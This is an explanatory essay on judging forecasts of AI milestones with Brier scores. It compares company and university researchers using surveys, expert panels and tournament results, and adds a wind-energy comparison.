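Suppose that in 2023 company researchers' 50% date for some milestone was 2045 and university researchers' was 2050, and that the event then happened in 2026. If both groups' forecasts follow a gamma curve of shape 2, they gave these probabilities for the event happening within three years:

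| | 50% date | Probability by 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company researchers | 2045 | 2.3% | 0.955 |
| University researchers | 2050 | 1.5% | 0.969 |

Company researchers score only slightly better because their forecast, though five years closer to the truth, was still 19 years too late. Both groups score close to 1, the worst possible score.

The score also doesn't indicate why company researchers gave the earlier date. They may have seen an unreleased model do unusually well on difficult proofs, they may have joined companies because they already expected fast progress, or they may own shares and find early dates easy to believe. Their score would be 0.955 in all three cases, because it depends only on the forecast probability and the outcome.

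More milestones that arrive early would not show which group is better informed. If ten in a row arrive before anyone expected them, the group with the earlier dates will be closer on all ten. A group that knew nothing about AI but subtracted ten years from everyone else's forecasts would be closer still. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore good evidence that the pooled forecast was too late, but poor evidence that any group with earlier dates was better informed.

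### Questions that can count against early forecasts

A fairer test would include milestones that arrive late or miss their deadlines, so that early forecasts can be wrong as well as right. For example, three groups might forecast ten yes-or-no questions, of which five turn out yes and five turn out no. The first group can partly tell which events will happen, the second expects everything early, and the third expects everything late.

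| Group | Probability for events that happened | Probability for events that did not | Score on the five that happened | Score on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 70% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Early on everything | 70% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Late on everything | 30% | 30% | 0.49 | 0.29 |

The informed group and the group that expects everything early score the same on the five events that happened, and their scores differ only on the other five questions.

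Levermore made a similar comparison with the 2016 milestones, using the median answers of respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been 0.29 if they had expected every milestone to take two-thirds as long, and about 0.27 if they had expected each to take one and a half times as long. When he shuffled the forecasts among the milestones, the score was 0.31, so respondents had some idea of which tasks would come first.

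A sector that forecast earlier dates for everything would therefore have done worse on these questions than the pooled forecast. That result covers events only up to February 2023, before the advances in mathematics. Levermore also rounded each probability down to the nearest one that respondents had given, so a task with a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten was counted as having a 10% chance within five and a half years. He thought this made the forecasters look more cautious and less accurate than they were.

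The number of questions can also mislead. Four of Levermore's ten successes involved writing Python code or answering factual questions, and all four owe much to the same advances in language models. A group that foresaw those advances would get credit four times for one correct judgment. Comparing the accuracy of industry and academic forecasts requires milestones from several fields, including physical tasks such as wiring a house, which the 2023 respondents expected to become feasible in 17 years.

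Comparing forecasts for different kinds of task could also help explain why one sector forecasts better. If private evidence gives company researchers an advantage, it should be largest for tasks close to their employers' work, such as replicating a machine learning paper (12 years away, according to the 2023 respondents) or researching and writing one (19 years). They should have little advantage in forecasting when AI will be able to wire a house. If they predict early dates for both kinds of task and both sets of dates are inaccurate, a general expectation of fast progress is the more likely explanation. Accuracy scores could not show whether people with that expectation end up at companies or develop it on the job, since both can produce identical forecasts.

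The 2019 survey may be the best source for such a test. Zhang and colleagues looked up the workplaces of all their respondents. They also gave people in the fixed-years framing deadlines of one, five and ten years, and the first two have passed. About 400 of the roughly 800 milestone forecasts should have used that framing, so the team could score them without fitting curves. If a fifth of those 400 came from people with no university post, as in the whole sample, that group would have made about 80.

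Zhang and colleagues planned to score their respondents as more milestones came due and see whether the most accurate ones gave different dates for human-level AI. This may reveal little, because they found in their 2022 paper no significant link between expecting milestones early and expecting human-level AI early (p = 0.695 in one model and 0.785 in another). Each person forecast only three milestones, so the survey could have missed a modest link. But if there is none, a sector could be better at predicting milestones without its date for human-level AI being any more reliable.

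### Results from expert panels

The monthly expert panel LEAP comes closest to reporting results by sector. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts about AI in science. They included 63 computer scientists and 57 industry professionals. One question asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem.

The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. All the expert groups, the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave similar answers. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis satisfies the panel's rules, the median forecast for 2030 has a Brier score of 0.64, and the scores of industry experts and computer scientists should be close to each other.

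Individual experts differed much more than the groups did. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, which would score 0.25 or better, and another quarter gave 10% or less, which would score 0.81 or worse. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts across LEAP's first three rounds, and that each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

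Some experts gave low answers for reasons unrelated to AI's ability. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and many of those who gave low forecasts thought this made a positive result by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible. They could have expected a proof in 2026 and still answered 5%. A fair comparison of industry and academia would have to check that both groups read the rules the same way.

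The experts' written explanations also suggest that company statements influenced some forecasts. Many of those who gave high probabilities cited a January 2025 statement by the head of DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the motion of fluids. Those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored such statements or dismissed them as corporate pronouncements. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a different problem, doesn't show who was right about DeepMind's claim.

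Public forecasting contests could provide more data. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes one with 421 participants, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. That is much earlier than the ESPAI date, probably because the organizers recruited mainly through social media and an AI newsletter. Cotra finished third and Wildeford fourteenth, and both follow the laboratories from outside. Seventy-three percent of participants reported professional or academic experience in AI, but comparing the sectors would require separating the two kinds of experience.

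### Whether closeness to a technology helps

One way to test whether working near a technology makes people better at forecasting it is to compare specialists with skilled generalists. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them domain experts and others superforecasters. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so the groups may not have been equally accurate about AI.

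Both groups in the tournament, including the experts, underestimated AI progress on three tests: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, scored his own predictions at a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than always answering 50%. He did best in areas he knew well and where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse when he relied on conversations with a few bullish experts or a vague sense that a subfield was "hot". His record suggests that familiarity with a field helps, and that outsiders can go wrong by trusting a few enthusiastic insiders.

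Wind power forecasts can be checked over a longer period. In a 2015 survey, 163 wind specialists typically forecast that costs would fall 24% to 30% by 2030. Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) found in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050* that costs had fallen far faster than predicted. Experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be about half what the earlier group had forecast for that year. Anyone who in 2015 had predicted a steeper fall would have come closer, whether they understood the coming improvements in turbines or were simply enthusiastic about wind.
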